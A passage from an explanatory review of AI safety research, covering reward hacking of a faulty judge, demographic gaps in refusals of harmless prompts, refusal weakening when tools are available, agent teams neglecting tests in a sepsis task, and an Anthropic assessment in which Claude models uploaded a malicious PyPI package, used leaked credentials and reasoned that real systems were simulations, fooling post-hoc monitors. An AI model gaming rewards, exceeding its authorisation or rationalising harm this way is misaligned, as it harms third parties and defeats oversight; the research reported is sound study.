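AIR protects against a bad judge of open-ended replies. In a stress test, Wang and colleagues replaced that judge with a rule that gave full marks to any reply containing a stock refusal phrase. The model trained with GRPO alone soon scored almost perfectly under this rule, but it was still not safe according to a stricter judge. The model trained with AIR also exploited the rule, but the stricter judge rated it much safer. Wang and colleagues did not report the reverse test, with a sound judge and a faulty answer key.

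The formula suggests that a wrong answer key could make the model's open replies worse. Suppose the key wrongly marks "no" as correct for a multiple-choice question about whether a robot may break a plate to free a trapped child. The ordinary part of the objective trains the model to choose "no". If the model keeps choosing "yes", it scores badly on the anchor and well on the open version, so G is negative. AIR treats a negative G as a sign that the open score is inflated, and its penalty pushes the model's open replies away from the right answer.

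Wang and colleagues set λ to only 0.0008, so the penalty is usually weak compared with the rest of the training signal. But GRPO learns only from differences among replies to the same prompt. If all the sampled replies to the open question are equally good, GRPO's own signal is zero and the penalty is the only training signal for those replies. A faulty key could therefore do harm on the very questions that the model answers well every time.

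Someone also has to write the answer key. If users disagree about the right answer, the anchor applies the same answer to all of them, unless the developer writes a separate key for each deployment, an approach similar to controllable safety policies. AIR can spread a known norm across many wordings, but it can't discover a norm that nobody thought to state, such as the one about plates.

### The same request from different people

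A shared norm should usually give the same answer whoever is asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested this with Gemma-3-12B by either stating the user's race or signalling identity only through dialect. Refusal rates on identical prompts differed significantly with the stated race, and refusals were much rarer when dialect was the only signal. The analysis included only prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered (706 in total), so the effect across all prompts would be smaller.

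Models' responses also vary with the people a prompt mentions, which is a separate problem. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to answer a survey about abortion in the role of various women. The same Llama model refused for 8% of White personas and 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other". No other model in the study refused.

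Some facts about a user, such as a peanut allergy, should change a language model's answers. Penalising every difference in answers between users would discourage allergy warnings as well as bias, so a developer has to decide beforehand which facts are relevant.

### Norms written as sentences

If a model learned its norms as sentences, people could read them, and the model could in principle apply them to any task. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning such rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. Its experiment was much simpler, with an agent crossing a 5-by-5 grid described in text while avoiding a dangerous square. In the basic version, the "constraint" was a table of probabilities rather than a sentence.

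A version built on a small language model, DistilBERT, never entered a dangerous square, but it reached the goal in only 20% of trials. With so few successes, the lack of violations means little, because an agent that stood still would also have had none. With a hand-written constraint, the same model succeeded in 90% of trials and rarely entered a dangerous square. The researchers later added a second dangerous square, but they kept training the constraint on new examples that included it, so they tested whether the constraint could be updated rather than whether it transferred.

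*MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for written rules. Its 3,000 questions come from education, finance and management, and the danger in them is only implied. In one example, a pupil hints at self-harm while asking about medicines. On average, 14 language models gave unsafe answers to 57.8% of the questions.

MENTOR retrieves relevant rules and gives them to the model along with the question. Experts wrote some of the rules, and the system derives others by having a model criticise and revise unsafe answers, then summarising each successful correction as a rule. The researchers built these rules from half of the questions and tested them on the other half, keeping questions that shared a scenario or specific risk in the same half. The share of unsafe answers fell to 4.4%.

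That figure also includes the benefit of checking each answer and revising any that fail, so the rules alone don't account for the whole improvement. The test scenarios were new but came from the same three fields. The rules were learned from a model's corrections rather than from what users had in common.

### From chat to action

As the first section described, models often refuse a request in chat but carry it out when they have tools. Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal activity of five models. For each model, they subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, which gave a direction associated with refusal. When tools were available, activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, weaker activity along it predicted an unsafe tool call moderately well.

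Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Increasing the activity enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or garbled the output. The weakened signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

When Gupta and colleagues added tools, they also changed the prompts to name specific tools, so wording could account for some of the difference. *Mind the GAP* included prompts that described a goal without naming any tool. It tested six models that were at the frontier in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when the models were given a safety reminder, it recorded 219 cases in which a model attempted the forbidden action and then refused the request in its final message. Software that blocked forbidden tool calls reduced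 leaks of private data, but the models attempted such calls just as often.

Training a model for agent work can also weaken its safety norms. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that safety-trained models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks, and less likely to refuse them, after further training on agent tasks. They restored much of the lost safety, without reducing performance on harmless tasks, by starting the agent's replies with automatically generated text that steers it towards refusing harmful requests.

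### From one agent to a team

A model that follows a norm when it works alone can stop following it when several copies divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, so they had to choose which to favour.

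With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop (3 points), while the other four models dropped 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task therefore did not predict its result on the other.

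Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients and to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points better once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

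Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system raised the sepsis score by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15, and combining the two raised it by 32. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the software or found problems, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious.

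The score needs careful interpretation, because software that treated every patient would catch every case and get a perfect score. It measures how the agents traded lives against cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as the standard. Even so, both arrangements used the same model and stated goals, and differed only in how the work was divided. Eight household robots could all avoid breaking plates and still leave a stack of them on the edge of the table if each assumed another would move it.

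### Misjudging what is real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements at face value and considered the incidents closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was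 biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

Some of the evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered information. When Anthropic made it clearer that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the signs that the system was real were unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw each of these signs on its own were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

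The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

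A safety cost c(s,a) depends on the state s, and these models misread the state or the limits of their permission. If a rule forbids a robot from breaking real plates but allows it to break toy ones, a robot that mistakes china for plastic will conclude that it is allowed to break the china. Making the rule stricter or more consistent across wordings wouldn't correct that mistake.

The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The conditions were also unusual, because the models were being tested with instructions to attack something and with the usual safeguards off. But Anthropic's checks before release had not predicted behaviour this severe. When Anthropic recreated the main incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.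 The newer models did so only after stating that the surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

The same bias can also cause a monitor to fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.
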